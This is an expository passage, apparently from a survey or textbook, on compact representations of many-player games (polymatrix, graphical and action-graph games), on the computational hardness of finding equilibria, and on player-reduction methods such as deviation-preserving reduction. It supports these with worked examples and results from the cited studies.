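A table with $m^k$ entries allows the neighbours' choices to combine in any way at all. In many situations their effects simply add up. A polymatrix game puts a two-player game on each edge of the graph. Each player picks one strategy, uses it in all their pairwise games, and receives the sum of the payoffs:

$$u_i(s) = \sum_{j \in N(i),\, j \neq i} u_{ij}(s_i, s_j)$$

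The four plots form a polymatrix game, because a factory next door takes 3 off the value of a house whatever stands on the other side. Plot 2's owner plays one game against each neighbour. In each game, a house earns 2.5 beside a house and −0.5 beside a factory, and a factory earns 1.5 beside either. Adding the payoffs from the two games gives the 5, 2, −1 and 3 in the table. If a second factory did no further harm because the first had already ruined the view, a house would be worth 5 with no factory next door and 2 with one or two. No pair of two-player games has payoffs that add up to those values.

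If each player has $k-1$ neighbours, the pairwise tables hold $n(k-1)m^2$ payoffs. In the 100-player example this is $100 \times 5 \times 4 = 2{,}000$, modestly fewer than the graphical form's 6,400. The advantage is much greater in denser graphs, because the polymatrix form grows in proportion to the number of neighbours while the graphical form grows exponentially. With twenty neighbours each, the polymatrix form needs 8,000 payoffs and the graphical form about 210 million. If all 100 players interact with each other, the polymatrix form needs 39,600.

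These tables are harder to fill because a simulator returns only a player's total payoff, so the analyst has to fit each pairwise game's contribution to the totals. Many splits give the same totals (the 5 for a house could be 4 from one side and 1 from the other), but the choice of split doesn't affect regret or equilibrium.

### Counting players on linked actions

Neither form captures the simple structure of the twenty-commuter game. Although the players are densely connected, the roads hardly interact, so a driver on the first road doesn't care how the remaining drivers split between the second and third.

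*Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, 2011) therefore builds the graph from actions, its word for strategies. Each player chooses one of the actions available to them. The payoff to an action depends only on how many players choose each of its neighbours in the graph, and an action can be its own neighbour. Everyone who chooses the same action gets the same payoff.

On the commuters' graph, each of the three roads is linked only to itself. Travel time on a road depends only on how many cars it carries, from one to twenty, so the game has $3 \times 20 = 60$ payoffs, compared with 630 in the count table. To simulate the game, the analyst can start with all twenty drivers on the first road, move them one at a time to the second, and then one at a time to the third. These 41 profiles cover every possible number of cars on every road, whereas the count table requires simulating 231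 profiles.

The general bound follows from the dots and bars used for symmetric games. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions and $I$ the largest number of neighbours that any action has. For a player who has chosen an action, the other $n-1$ players fall into at most $I+1$ groups, one for each neighbouring action and one for everybody elsewhere. The payoffs therefore number at most

$$|A| \binom{n-1+I}{I}$$

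For fixed $I$ this is polynomial in the number of players.

A location game shows how counting and sparsity work together. In the Coffee Shop game of Jiang and colleagues, each of $n$ players opens a shop in one of $B$ city blocks or stays out of the market. A shop's profit depends on the number of shops in its own block, the number in the surrounding blocks and the number farther away. Every block affects every other, so a plain action graph would have to link them all and would be no smaller than a count table. But the profit depends only on three totals. Jiang and colleagues add what they call function nodes to the graph, each of which computes a quantity from the counts. Here each block gets one node for the total in the surrounding blocks and one for the total farther away, so it has three neighbours, including itself. The $n-1$ rivals then fall into four groups (same block, surrounding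 blocks, farther away, out of the market), and the number of payoffs for opening a shop is

$$B \binom{n+2}{3} = \frac{B\,n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

With 80 players and a grid of five blocks by five, this comes to $25 \times 88{,}560 = 2{,}214{,}000$.

| Form | Payoffs for 80 players and 25 blocks |
|---|---|
| Normal form | about $10^{115}$ |
| Count table | about $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Action graph with totals | 2,214,000 |

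Symmetry shrinks the table by ninety orders of magnitude, but it is still too large for anyone to fill. Using only the three totals that matter shrinks it by another nineteen.

An action graph can also record that two players affect each other only if they make certain choices, which Jiang and colleagues call context-specific independence. For example, factories next door to plot 2 lower its owner's payoff from a house but not from a factory. The graphical game stores the factory's payoff of 3 four times. In an action graph where each owner has their own two actions, that factory has no neighbours, so the graph stores its payoff once. The four plots together need 16 payoffs instead of 24.

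Any game can be written in this form by giving each player a separate set of actions, though a game without structure gets no smaller. Graphical and symmetric games can be converted without getting larger. So can polymatrix games, if payoffs can be sums over function nodes, and congestion games, in which players choose sets of facilities and their payoffs depend on how crowded each facility is. Congestion games are less general than this form because they always have a pure equilibrium, and many games don't.

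The rule that all players who choose the same action earn the same payoff can be awkward. For example, commuters who value their time differently cannot share a vertex, so each kind of commuter needs its own copy of each road, with a function node to add up the cars on all the copies.

### Computing deviation payoffs

With 100 players and two strategies, a deviation payoff in the normal form is a sum of $2^{99}$ terms. In a graphical game, the choices of players outside the neighbourhood drop out because they affect neither the payoff nor anyone else's probabilities. If each neighbourhood has six players, including the player whose payoff is being computed, $2^5 = 32$ terms remain. In a polymatrix game, the payoff is a sum of pairwise payoffs, so the solver can average over each neighbour separately, which takes ten terms for five neighbours with two strategies each.

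Action-graph games need a little more work, since the solver has to find the probability of each count. Jiang and colleagues first lump together all the actions that don't affect the one under consideration. They then add the players one at a time. To find the number of other cars on the first road, start with a probability of 1 that the road is empty. If driver $j$ takes the road with probability $p_j$, the probability of $c$ cars after adding that driver is

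$$P_j(c) = (1-p_j)\,P_{j-1}(c) + p_j\,P_{j-1}(c-1)$$

After nineteen drivers, the solver weights the twenty possible travel times by their probabilities. The whole calculation takes about 400 multiplications.

Each driver can have a different $p_j$, so the method also works for asymmetric mixed profiles, which the multinomial formula for symmetric games cannot handle. When all players use the same mixture, the multinomial formula is faster, and vectorised versions of it scale to games with hundreds of players.

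In tests by Jiang and colleagues, computing one expected payoff in the 80-player Coffee Shop game took about a second with an action graph, while the normal-form software they used for comparison ran out of memory beyond five players. They also used their method of computing expected payoffs in the Govindan-Wilson algorithm, which starts from an altered game with a known equilibrium and tracks the equilibrium as the alteration shrinks to nothing. The action-graph and normal-form versions of the algorithm follow the same path to the same equilibrium, so any difference in running time comes from the representation. On a game in which six players choose a field of study and a level of education, the action-graph version was about 100 times faster. With twenty players and thirteen choices, where the normal form has about $4 \times 10^{23}$ payoffs, it found an equilibrium in 860 seconds.

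### Why equilibria can still be hard to find

A compact form reduces the computation in each step of a search, but it doesn't limit the number of steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for graphical, polymatrix and action-graph games. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would yield one for every problem in the class, but nobody has found one.

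Finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete for two-player games in normal form, so compact games are no worse in that respect. But running time is measured against the size of the input, and compact games have much smaller inputs. Trying all $2^{100}$ pure profiles of the 100-player game takes time roughly proportional to the size of its normal form, so brute force looks efficient by that measure, but it is far too slow relative to the 6,400 payoffs in the compact form. Jiang and colleagues regard membership of PPAD as good news for action-graph games, because it lets an analyst convert the problem into a two-player game whose size is polynomial in the compact form.

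Approximate equilibria can also be hard to compute. Rubinstein (2014), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for some small constant $\varepsilon$, finding an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in polymatrix games where each player has two strategies and three neighbours. Deligkas and colleagues found that the exact threshold for graphical games with two strategies per player is 1/2, with payoffs between 0 and 1. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player's regret is at most 1/2, since each picks a best response at least half the time. Guaranteeing any constant below 1/2 is PPAD-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every game unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

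A stricter standard requires every strategy that a player uses, however rarely, to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. For games in which each player has two strategies and at most five neighbours, Deligkas and colleagues give a simple algorithm that achieves $\varepsilon = 31/33$. This is about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is very weak. They also prove that achieving a smaller $\varepsilon$ is PPAD-complete.

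These are worst-case results, and the games behind them are artificial. The proof builds players who behave as logic gates. For example, one player does best by choosing the opposite of a neighbour's choice, and another by choosing "one" only if two neighbours both do. Together the players form a circuit, and any approximate equilibrium of the game solves a hard problem about it. A simulated market or network is unlikely to contain such a circuit. The theorems rule out a fast algorithm with a guarantee for every sparse game, but the 860-second solution shows that a particular large game can still be solved in reasonable time.

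Some restrictions on the graph do bring guarantees. If the graph is a tree, the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues works from the leaves to a root. For each player, it lists the pairs of mixed strategies, one for that player and one for the next player towards the root, that are consistent with an equilibrium among everyone farther out. At the root, it picks a strategy compatible with all the incoming lists, then works back to the leaves, fixing the other players' strategies. To keep the lists finite, it considers only probabilities on a grid.

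For a fixed neighbourhood size, the running time is polynomial in the number of players and in $1/\varepsilon$. The grid must be finer for larger neighbourhoods, but not when players are added farther away. With neighbourhoods of four, payoffs between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the guarantee requires steps of 1/5,120, much finer than the 1/100 used in the paper's worked example. The lists contain an approximation to every equilibrium of the game, so an analyst can also look for the one with the highest total payoff.

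If a graph is nearly a tree, merging players can turn it into one. On the road with ten plots on each side, merging each pair of facing plots gives a chain of ten merged players with nine strategies each. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of players in the largest merged group. Exact equilibria are harder to find, even on trees. Deligkas and colleagues cite a proof that finding one is PPAD-complete for polymatrix games on trees with twenty strategies per player.

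An action-graph game can be hard to solve even when its graph is simple. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2008) gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for games with a graph close to a tree, a bounded number of neighbours per action, and a small, fixed number of player types, where players of one type have the same actions available. The algorithm needs few types because it searches only for equilibria in which players of the same type behave alike. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the graph is a tree but the number of types can grow, or if all players are of one type but the graph can be arbitrary. In both cases, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

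Analysts have an easier task if they can accept a different solution concept, correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends a strategy to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Jiang and colleagues show how to compute an approximate correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for basic action-graph games, which have no function nodes. The result depends on calculating expected payoffs quickly, and the graph doesn't have to be a tree. However, a correlated equilibrium needs a mediator or an equivalent shared signal, and many of the markets that analysts simulate have neither.

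### Where the graph comes from

All three forms need a graph before the analyst can fill in any tables, and a simulator does not supply one. Li and Wellman object that such structure is "generally not given and will not hold exactly" in the games analysts care about. A query of the 100-player game returns 100 payoffs but does not show which of the other 99 players' choices affected each one. If a player has five neighbours, there are about 71.5 million possible sets of them.

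An analyst can look for links by changing one player's strategy, holding the rest fixed and seeing whose payoffs change. A single test can miss a link because noise hides a small effect, or because the link has no effect at the profile tested. For example, while plot 2 holds a factory, nothing that happens on plot 1 changes what plot 2's owner earns. To rule out a link completely, the analyst would have to repeat the test for every combination of the other players' choices, which is the exponential task the graph was supposed to avoid.

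Leaving out a real neighbour does more damage than including a false one. A false neighbour multiplies the size of the player's table by $m$ and spreads the samples more thinly, but the entries still converge to the right values. But suppose the analyst overlooks plot 3's effect on plot 2. In random profiles plot 3 holds a factory half the time, so the estimated value of a house on plot 2, next to a house on plot 1, converges to 3.5, the average of 5 without the factory and 2 with it. More queries do not correct this error. Because 3.5 is more than the 3 from a factory, the estimated game has an equilibrium with houses on plots 1 and 2 and factories on plots 3 and 4. In the true game, the owner of plot 2 earns 2 in that profile and could earn 3 by switching to a factory.

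The objection is more serious for some simulators than others. An analyst may be able to infer the neighbourhoods from the physical layout of plots or the wiring of a computer network, and one who wrote the simulator can sometimes read them from the code. But in a simulated financial market, every order can move a price that everyone pays, so each trader's neighbourhood is strictly the whole market, even if most traders' effects on each other are tiny. A graph can only include or omit a link, so the analyst must decide which effects are small enough to ignore, usually from the same noisy payoffs that fill the tables.

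## Replacing many players by a few

When every trader in a simulated market can affect every other, and there are too many strategies for a count table, analysts mostly use player reduction. This method approximates the full game by a reduced game with the same strategies and far fewer players. Analysts simulate a small selection of full-game profiles, use the results to fill the reduced game's payoff table, solve the reduced game, and treat its equilibria as approximate equilibria of the full game.

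The count table for a symmetric game in which 25 agents choose among five strategies has $\binom{29}{4} = 23{,}751$ profiles, whereas a reduced game with five players and the same strategies has only 126. Here "agents" refers to the full game and "players" to the reduced one. The three main reductions differ in which full-game payoffs they use to fill in those 126 profiles.

### Hierarchical reduction

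Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005) introduced the first of these methods in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*. They divide the $N$ agents into $n$ coalitions of equal size, and all the agents in a coalition must play the same strategy. Each player in the reduced game chooses for one coalition and receives the payoff of a single member. Write $w_a$ for the payoff to strategy $a$ in a profile with given counts. The reduced game's payoffs are then

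$$w^{H}_a(c_1, \dots, c_m) = w_a\!\left(\tfrac{N}{n}\,c_1, \dots, \tfrac{N}{n}\,c_m\right)$$

With 25 agents and five players, each player represents a coalition of five agents. If two players choose the first strategy, one the second and two the third, the payoffs come from the full-game profile with 10, 5 and 10 agents on those strategies. That one profile supplies all three payoffs, so the analyst has to simulate 126 full-game profiles.

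The group was choosing among 35 versions of its own agent for a trading competition in which eight software agents bid for flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets on behalf of travellers. It needed a shortcut because a reliable payoff estimate for one profile took about two hours, and the count table had 118 million profiles. A four-player reduction cuts this to 73,815 profiles, and a two-player reduction to 630. Over ten months of almost continuous simulation, the group evaluated about three-quarters of the two-player game and 2.4 per cent of the four-player game. From these results, it confirmed five pure equilibria of the two-player game and concluded that about two-thirds of the 35 strategies would probably prove unstable.

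The reduction relies on payoffs changing gradually with the number of agents on each strategy. If they do, simulating only even numbers, or only multiples of five, loses little. Wellman and colleagues checked this on a sealed-bid auction whose solution is known. Each bidder draws a private value between 0 and 1 at random and bids a fixed fraction of it, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. With $N$ bidders, the only symmetric equilibrium fraction is $(N-1)/N$, which is 3/4 for four bidders. Reducing four bidders to two players gives

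$$\frac{N(n-1)}{n + N(n-1)} = \frac{4 \times 1}{2 + 4 \times 1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Simulating an auction with only two bidders instead would give 1/2. In the four-bidder auction, the regret at 1/2 is nearly ten times the regret at 2/3. For 25 bidders and five players, the reduced game gives 0.952 and a real five-bidder auction gives 0.8, while the true answer is 0.96. The reduced game's fractions are slightly too low because a coalition that raises its fraction makes its own members bid harder against each other.

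They also solved reductions of thousands of randomly generated games with four to twelve agents and two strategies. Average regret fell most when the number of players in the reduced game rose from one, where every agent plays the same strategy, to two. Each further increase helped less. This pattern is not guaranteed to hold in other games, and Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case an equilibrium of the reduced game can be arbitrarily far from equilibrium in the full game.

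### Why a coalition misjudges an individual's incentives

An equilibrium requires that no agent can gain by changing strategy alone, but a hierarchical reduction leaves out the profiles in which only one agent has changed. With 25 agents reduced to five players, the smallest change moves five agents at once. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, show how this can cause errors in a game where agents pay to create links to each other and benefit from being in a connected network.

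Suppose that an agent who creates links loses 3, and that everyone receives 10 if at least five agents create links, which is enough to hold the network together. If nobody creates links, an agent who starts alone loses 3 and gains nothing, so having no network is an equilibrium of the full game. In the reduced game, a player who switches to creating links brings in five agents. The network forms, and each of them earns $10 - 3 = 7$. Having no network is therefore not an equilibrium of the reduced game.

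Now suppose that the network needs 21 agents, and that all 25 create links and earn 7 each. If one agent stops, 24 remain, so the network survives and that agent earns 10. The profile is therefore not an equilibrium of the full game. But when a player in the reduced game stops, five agents stop and only 20 remain, so the network collapses and the player's payoff falls from 7 to 0. This makes the profile an equilibrium of the reduced game, although its regret in the full game is 3.

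### Twins reduction

The obvious remedy is to let each player stand for a single agent. Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer (2012) did this in *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, which they first presented in 2008. Their method reduces a symmetric game to one with two players, called twins. Each twin treats itself as one agent and the other twin as all the remaining agents. If one plays $a$ and the other plays $b$, the first gets what a lone agent on $a$ earns when the other 24 play $b$. The second gets what a lone agent on $b$ earns when the other 24 play $a$. The two payoffs in one reduced profile come from two different full-game profiles. Five strategies require 25 full-game profiles, five in which all agents play the same strategy and 20 in which one agent differs from the rest.

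The analyst looks for equilibria in which both twins use the same strategy. In such an equilibrium, neither twin can gain by switching strategies, so no single agent can gain either, to the extent that the reduced payoffs are accurate.

Ficici and colleagues designed the method for games whose players differ. They sort similar players into clusters and represent each cluster by a pair of twins. In one test, 100 vendors of two broad types chose between two locations. A reduced game with one player per cluster led to an average regret of 17.56, and replacing each of those players with twins cut it to 3.06.

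A small example shows the strengths and limits of the twins. Suppose ten people decide independently whether to visit a bar that holds four. A visitor gets 4 if attendance is within capacity and loses 6 otherwise, while anyone who stays home gets 0. A two-player hierarchical reduction moves people five at a time, so any visit overfills the bar and the only equilibrium has everyone at home. In the full game, one person who went alone would get 4, which matches the regret of 4.0 that Ficici and colleagues measured for this solution. Their own method had a regret of 0.48.

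If an analyst fills the twins' table by direct simulation, however, the table covers only an empty bar and a bar with nine other visitors. The payoff for visiting is 4 if the bar is empty and −6 if nine others visit, so the twins are indifferent when each visits with probability 0.4, for every capacity from one to nine. In the full game, the symmetric equilibrium probability of visiting is about 0.35 when the bar holds four and 0.57 when it holds six. Ficici and colleagues avoided some of this error by using linear regression to estimate the twins' payoffs from randomly chosen profiles. With only two players, the reduced game also has no profile that uses three strategies, so it omits any interaction among three.

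### Deviation-preserving reduction

Wiedenbeck and Wellman keep the twins' view of oneself as a single agent, but allow more than one opponent. In their deviation-preserving reduction, each player stands for one agent, and the other $n-1$ players stand for the other $N-1$ agents in equal shares. The rule is simplest in terms of opponent configurations. As in the count tables, let $v_a(c)$ be the payoff to strategy $a$ when the opponents' choices have counts $c$. Then

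$$v^{D}_a(c) = v_a\!\left(\tfrac{N-1}{n-1}\,c\right)$$

With 25 agents and five players, the factor is $24/4 = 6$. Consider again the reduced profile with two players on the first strategy, one on the second and two on the third. A player on the first strategy has opponents in the proportions 1, 1 and 2, which become 6, 6 and 12 agents. Adding the player's own agent gives a full-game profile of 7, 6 and 12. The other two payoffs come from different profiles:

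| Payoff to | Hierarchical: agents on each strategy | Deviation-preserving: agents on each strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First strategy | 10, 5, 10 | **7**, 6, 12 |
| Second strategy | 10, 5, 10 | 12, **1**, 12 |
| Third strategy | 10, 5, 10 | 12, 6, **7** |

When the reduced game has two players, the factor is $N-1$, and the result for a symmetric game is exactly the twins reduction. The Python library gameanalysis implements the twins reduction as a deviation-preserving reduction to two players.

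The reduced game's count table has $m\binom{n+m-2}{n-1}$ payoffs, and each now needs its own full-game profile. For five players and five strategies, there are $5 \times 70 = 350$ payoffs.

| Method, for 25 agents and 5 strategies | Full-game profiles to simulate |
|---|---|
| No reduction | 23,751 |
| Hierarchical, 5 players | 126 |
| Twins | 25 |
| Deviation-preserving, 5 players | 350 |

The deviation-preserving reduction needs at most $m$ times as many profiles as the hierarchical reduction with the same number of players, and here it needs nearly three times as many. Its 350 profiles don't depend on the number of agents. With 1,001 agents, the full count table would have about 42 billion profiles, and the five-player reduction would still need only 350. Player reduction therefore cuts the number of runs, but each run still has to simulate all 1,001 agents.

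The method is named for its guarantee that a profile in which every agent plays strategy $a$ is an equilibrium of the full game exactly when every player playing $a$ is an equilibrium of the reduced game. If all $n-1$ opponents in the reduced game play $a$, multiplying their number by $(N-1)/(n-1)$ gives $N-1$ agents on $a$, which is what an agent in the full game faces when all the others play $a$. A player who stays with $a$ therefore gets the full-game payoff for staying, and a player who switches to any other strategy $b$ gets the full-game payoff for switching alone. Because these payoffs match, the profile has the same regret in both games, so the reduction preserves both equilibria and near-equilibria of this kind.

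In the sealed-bid auction, a deviation-preserving reduction gives the correct fraction of 3/4 with only two players. It also gets both network examples right, because it treats a player who starts or stops creating links as one agent among 25. The guarantee doesn't extend to equilibria in which agents play different strategies or randomise.

The reduction discards much of the simulated data. For example, simulating the profile with 7, 6 and 12 agents yields a payoff for each of three strategies, but the reduction keeps only the first. Wiedenbeck and Wellman also tried a variant that requires fewer simulations. Another entry in the reduced table uses the profile with 6, 7 and 12 agents, which differs from the first profile by a single agent. If payoffs change gradually, one of the two profiles can be used for both entries. This lowers the number of profiles to simulate from 350 to 245. In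 *Learning Payoffs in Large Symmetric Games*, Wiedenbeck and Wellman take a more ambitious approach, fitting a regression to all the data, including what the reduction discards, to predict the payoffs of profiles that nobody has simulated.

The scaled counts are not always whole numbers. Hierarchical reduction guarantees whole numbers only if $n$ divides $N$, and deviation-preserving reduction only if $n-1$ divides $N-1$. For example, if hierarchical reduction replaces twelve agents with five players, a reduced profile with 3, 1 and 1 players on three strategies scales to 7.2, 2.4 and 2.4 agents. The rule in the 2012 paper rounds these down and assigns the leftover agent to the first strategy, for counts of 8, 2 and 2. The gameanalysis library assigns it to the strategy with the largest rounding error, for counts of 7, 3 and 2, which are closer to the intended proportions.

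All three methods extend to role-symmetric games, with the analyst choosing a number of players for each role. A market with ten buyers and ten sellers, for example, might be reduced to two players per role. In the deviation-preserving reduction, a buyer-player's payoff then comes from the full-game profile in which that player stands for one buyer, the other buyer-player stands for the remaining nine, and each seller-player stands for five sellers.

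### The smoothness assumption

These methods leave most full-game profiles unsimulated and assume that nothing surprising happens in them. Kearns and Mansour (2013) formalise a related condition in *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence*, a paper first presented in 2002. In their games, every player can affect every other, but only through a single summary of what everyone does, such as the share of votes that a party receives. They treat the case of two actions per player. Let $S(x)$ be the value of the summary, between 0 and 1, when the players' actions are $x$. The influence of player $i$ is the most that this player can change the summary by switching action:

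$$\tau_i = \max_x \big|\,S(x[i{:}0]) - S(x[i{:}1])\,\big|$$

Here $x[i{:}0]$ is the action profile $x$ with player $i$'s action set to 0. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the summary, and the payoff functions have slopes of at most $\rho$. If no player's influence exceeds $\tau$, a player who switches actions can change another player's payoff by at most $\tau\rho$. In an election with $N$ voters, where the summary is a vote share, $\tau = 1/N$.

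Under these conditions, Kearns and Mansour give an algorithm that finds a pure profile with regret of order $\epsilon + \tau\rho$, in time polynomial in the number of players, $1/\epsilon$ and $\rho$. If the slopes stay fixed while the population grows, $\tau\rho$ shrinks towards zero and the approximation can be made arbitrarily good. Their theorem does not bound the error of player reductions, but $\tau$ and $\rho$ help to show where reductions go wrong.

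Suppose that payoffs depend on the share of agents playing one of two strategies. When one agent out of 25 switches, the share moves by 1/25. In a five-player hierarchical reduction, four other agents switch with it, so the share moves by 5/25, and the reduced game's payoff from switching can be wrong by up to $4\rho/25 = 0.16\rho$. With 1,000 agents reduced to five players, the possible error is $199\rho/1000$, or about $0.2\rho$. The error doesn't vanish as the population grows, because each coalition remains a fifth of the population while a single agent's influence shrinks toward zero.

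A deviation-preserving reduction removes that error, but another remains when agents randomise. If each agent plays the first strategy with probability 1/2, the share of the other 24 agents on that strategy in the full game averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.10. In the reduced game, each of the four opponents represents six agents, so the share still averages 0.5 but has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the payoff is linear in the share, only the average matters and the deviation payoff is exact, whatever the number of players. If the payoff is curved, the extra spread distorts the deviation payoff. For example, when the payoff is the square of the share, the true deviation payoff is 0.260, but the reduced game gives 0.3125.

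The bar is a harder case because the payoff from visiting drops from 4 to −6 as soon as the bar is one person over capacity. A four-player deviation-preserving reduction of the ten-person game only uses payoffs for 0, 3, 6 or 9 other visitors. A bar that holds four, five or six people has room for one more when three others visit, but not when six do. All three capacities therefore produce the same reduced game, and in its symmetric equilibrium everyone visits with probability 0.43. The correct probability ranges from 0.35 to 0.57, depending on the capacity.

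It is easy to construct a game in which the assumption fails completely. Let 25 agents choose between A and B. Strategy A pays 1 if an even number of the others play A and −1 if an odd number do, while B always pays 0. Suppose each agent plays A with probability $p$. The deviation payoff to A is the chance that an even number of the other 24 play A minus the chance that an odd number do:

$$u_A(p) = (1 - 2p)^{24}$$

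This is zero at $p = 1/2$, where A and B have the same payoff, so everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. Everyone playing A is another, because 24 is even and A then has a payoff of 1.

In the five-player deviation-preserving reduction, the number of opponents on A is 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24. These are all even, so A always yields a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 0, which makes B strictly dominated. An analyst who eliminates dominated strategies will remove B and report everyone playing A as the only equilibrium. By the theorem, this is also an equilibrium of the full game. However, the reduced game omits the full game's equilibrium at one half and the approximate equilibria around it. In the full game, every mixture with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7 has a regret of less than a billionth.

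Here $\tau\rho$ is as large as it can be. If the summary is the share of agents on A, one agent moves it by 1/25, but the payoff to A has to change by 2 over that distance, which requires a slope of 50. The product of 1/25 and 50 is 2, the entire range of payoffs. The hierarchical reduction of the same game happens to keep the equilibrium at one half because its coalitions have an odd number of members, so an agent on A has 4, 9, 14, 19 or 24 others there, a mixture of even and odd numbers. A nine-player deviation-preserving reduction, which samples multiples of three, would also show the alternation. Solving a game at two levels of reduction is therefore a useful check, especially if the step sizes have no common factor.

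No market is likely to have payoffs like these. Finding out how often reductions fail in practice requires tests, because the example provides little evidence about that.

### Tests on games small enough to solve

The games that most need a reduction are too large to solve in full, so nobody can compare their reduced equilibria with the true ones. Wiedenbeck and Wellman therefore tested the methods on medium-sized games, mostly with twelve agents and six strategies, which gives a manageable 6,188 profiles. They used 250 instances of each of three kinds of game. They randomly generated congestion games and local-effect games, in which the payoff to an action depends on how many agents choose it and how many choose the actions adjacent to it in a graph. The third kind was credit-network games, in which agents decide how much credit to extend to each other, knowing that borrowers may default,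 and a simulator computes the payoffs. The 250 credit-network instances differ only in noise, because Wiedenbeck and Wellman created them by simulating each profile of one game 100 times and randomly recombining the samples.

For each instance they found one symmetric equilibrium of the reduced game by running replicator dynamics from the uniform mixture, then calculated its regret in the full game. (Their paper prints the regret formula without subtracting the payoff to the mixture itself, and on that formula even an exact equilibrium would not generally have zero regret.)

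Hierarchical reduction needs fewer profiles than deviation-preserving reduction for the same number of players, so it is fairer to compare each deviation-preserving reduction with the nearest hierarchical one that uses at least as many profiles. The deviation-preserving reduction had lower regret in every such comparison, across all kinds and sizes of game, and all but two of the differences were statistically significant. Both exceptions compared a four-player deviation-preserving reduction (336 profiles) with a six-player hierarchical one (462 profiles), one in the twelve-agent congestion games and the other in the credit network. In a further set of congestion games with 100 agents and two strategies, the gap between the methods was clear.

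Hierarchical reduction sometimes got worse as players were added to the reduced game. In the local-effect games, its regret rose at five, seven and eight players, the sizes that do not evenly divide the full game's twelve players. Deviation-preserving reductions performed consistently well, even though at the sizes above two they could not evenly divide each player's eleven opponents, because eleven is prime.

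Three-player deviation-preserving reductions also had lower regret than the twins in every kind of game, although the difference was not significant in the credit network until a fourth player was added. The twins did far worse when linear regression supplied their payoffs, with about ten times the regret of the other methods in the local-effect games. The regression has to predict payoffs for profiles in which nearly everyone plays the same strategy, and random profiles are almost never of this kind. Adding the more informative profiles from a deviation-preserving reduction barely helped, probably because these games' payoffs are not linear.

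A low regret doesn't mean that the reduced equilibrium resembles the full game's. Wiedenbeck and Wellman measured resemblance in two ways. One is the number of strategies that are in the support of one equilibrium but not the other, ignoring strategies with a probability below 0.01. The other is the distance between the two mixtures, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences in probability. A four-player hierarchical reduction and a three-player deviation-preserving one both take 126 profiles here, so their results are directly comparable:

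| Average over 250 instances | Support difference, hierarchical | Support difference, deviation-preserving | Distance, hierarchical | Distance, deviation-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion games | 1.05 | 0.17 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Local-effect games | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Credit network | 3.72 | 1.64 | 0.860 | 0.690 |

For the same amount of simulation, the newer method recovers the support almost perfectly in the first two kinds of game. In the credit network it gets between one and two of the six strategies wrong, and the distance of 0.690 is large given that two different pure strategies are 1.41 apart.

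Adding players to the reduced game does not give deviation-preserving reduction an advantage there. With five players, the hierarchical and deviation-preserving methods are about equally far from the full-game mixture (0.643 and 0.641). With six, hierarchical reduction is significantly better on both support difference (1.19 against 1.39) and distance (0.467 against 0.564), and it needs only 462 profiles, compared with 1,512 for deviation-preserving reduction. Twins reduction also did about as well on these measures as the larger deviation-preserving reductions.

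The credit-network game may have several equilibria, which could explain this result. The comparison uses only one equilibrium from each game, so a reduced solution close to a different equilibrium of the full game would have low regret but a large distance. The credit network is also a single game, and the only one of the three whose payoffs came from a simulator. The evidence is strong that deviation-preserving reduction gives low-regret solutions, but weaker that analysts can trust the particular mixture it returns.

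The last test concerned dominated strategies, which analysts often remove before solving a game. They do this repeatedly, because removing one strategy may leave another dominated. Wiedenbeck and Wellman counted the strategies that survived this process in the full game but not in the reduced one. In congestion games, the twins reduction and the deviation-preserving reductions wrongly eliminated fewer strategies than hierarchical reduction did, even when the twins reduction used 36 profiles and hierarchical reduction used 126. The credit network game had no dominated strategies, yet the twins reduction eliminated many strategies. Four-player deviation-preserving reductions almost entirely avoided this error. For every method, adding players to the reduced game made wrong eliminations rarer, so an analyst who has simulated only a very small reduced game should be cautious about using it to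 discard strategies.

### Checking a reduced equilibrium in a large market

Researchers have tested large reductions mainly on financial markets. In a continuous double auction, which most stock exchanges use, traders can post offers to buy or sell at any time, and a trade occurs as soon as two offers are compatible. According to Wiedenbeck and Wellman, the most comprehensive simulation study of this format as of 2012 was Schvartzman and Wellman's, published in 2009. It covered 16 agents and 14 strategies, whereas most earlier studies had compared between two and five strategies. The full count table has 68 million profiles, and a reduction to four players left 2,380. A deviation-preserving reduction to four players would have required 7,840.

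Brinkman (2018) used deviation-preserving reduction on larger markets in *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. One part of the thesis is about how efficient a market is when traders shade their bids, which means they hold out for a better price than they would be willing to accept. The markets have 4, 10 or 100 buyers and an equal number of sellers. Brinkman reduced each role to four players, which leaves the smallest market unchanged.

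Even a complete four-player reduction of the largest market would need about 16 billion profiles in the version with 31 strategies per role. Brinkman therefore began with restricted games in which each role had a single strategy, solved them, tested every deviation to a strategy outside the restricted game, and added the best such strategy if switching to it raised an agent's payoff. This search favours equilibria in which agents use only a few strategies and can miss others.

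Each equilibrium that survived the search was an equilibrium only of the reduced game, so Brinkman checked it in the full market. To estimate a strategy's payoff, the analyst has one agent play it while all the others draw their strategies at random from the equilibrium mixture. Repeating this for each strategy gives an estimate of the regret with all 200 agents present. To allow for noise, Brinkman used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed payoffs and recalculates the regret, and took a high percentile of the results as an upper confidence bound.

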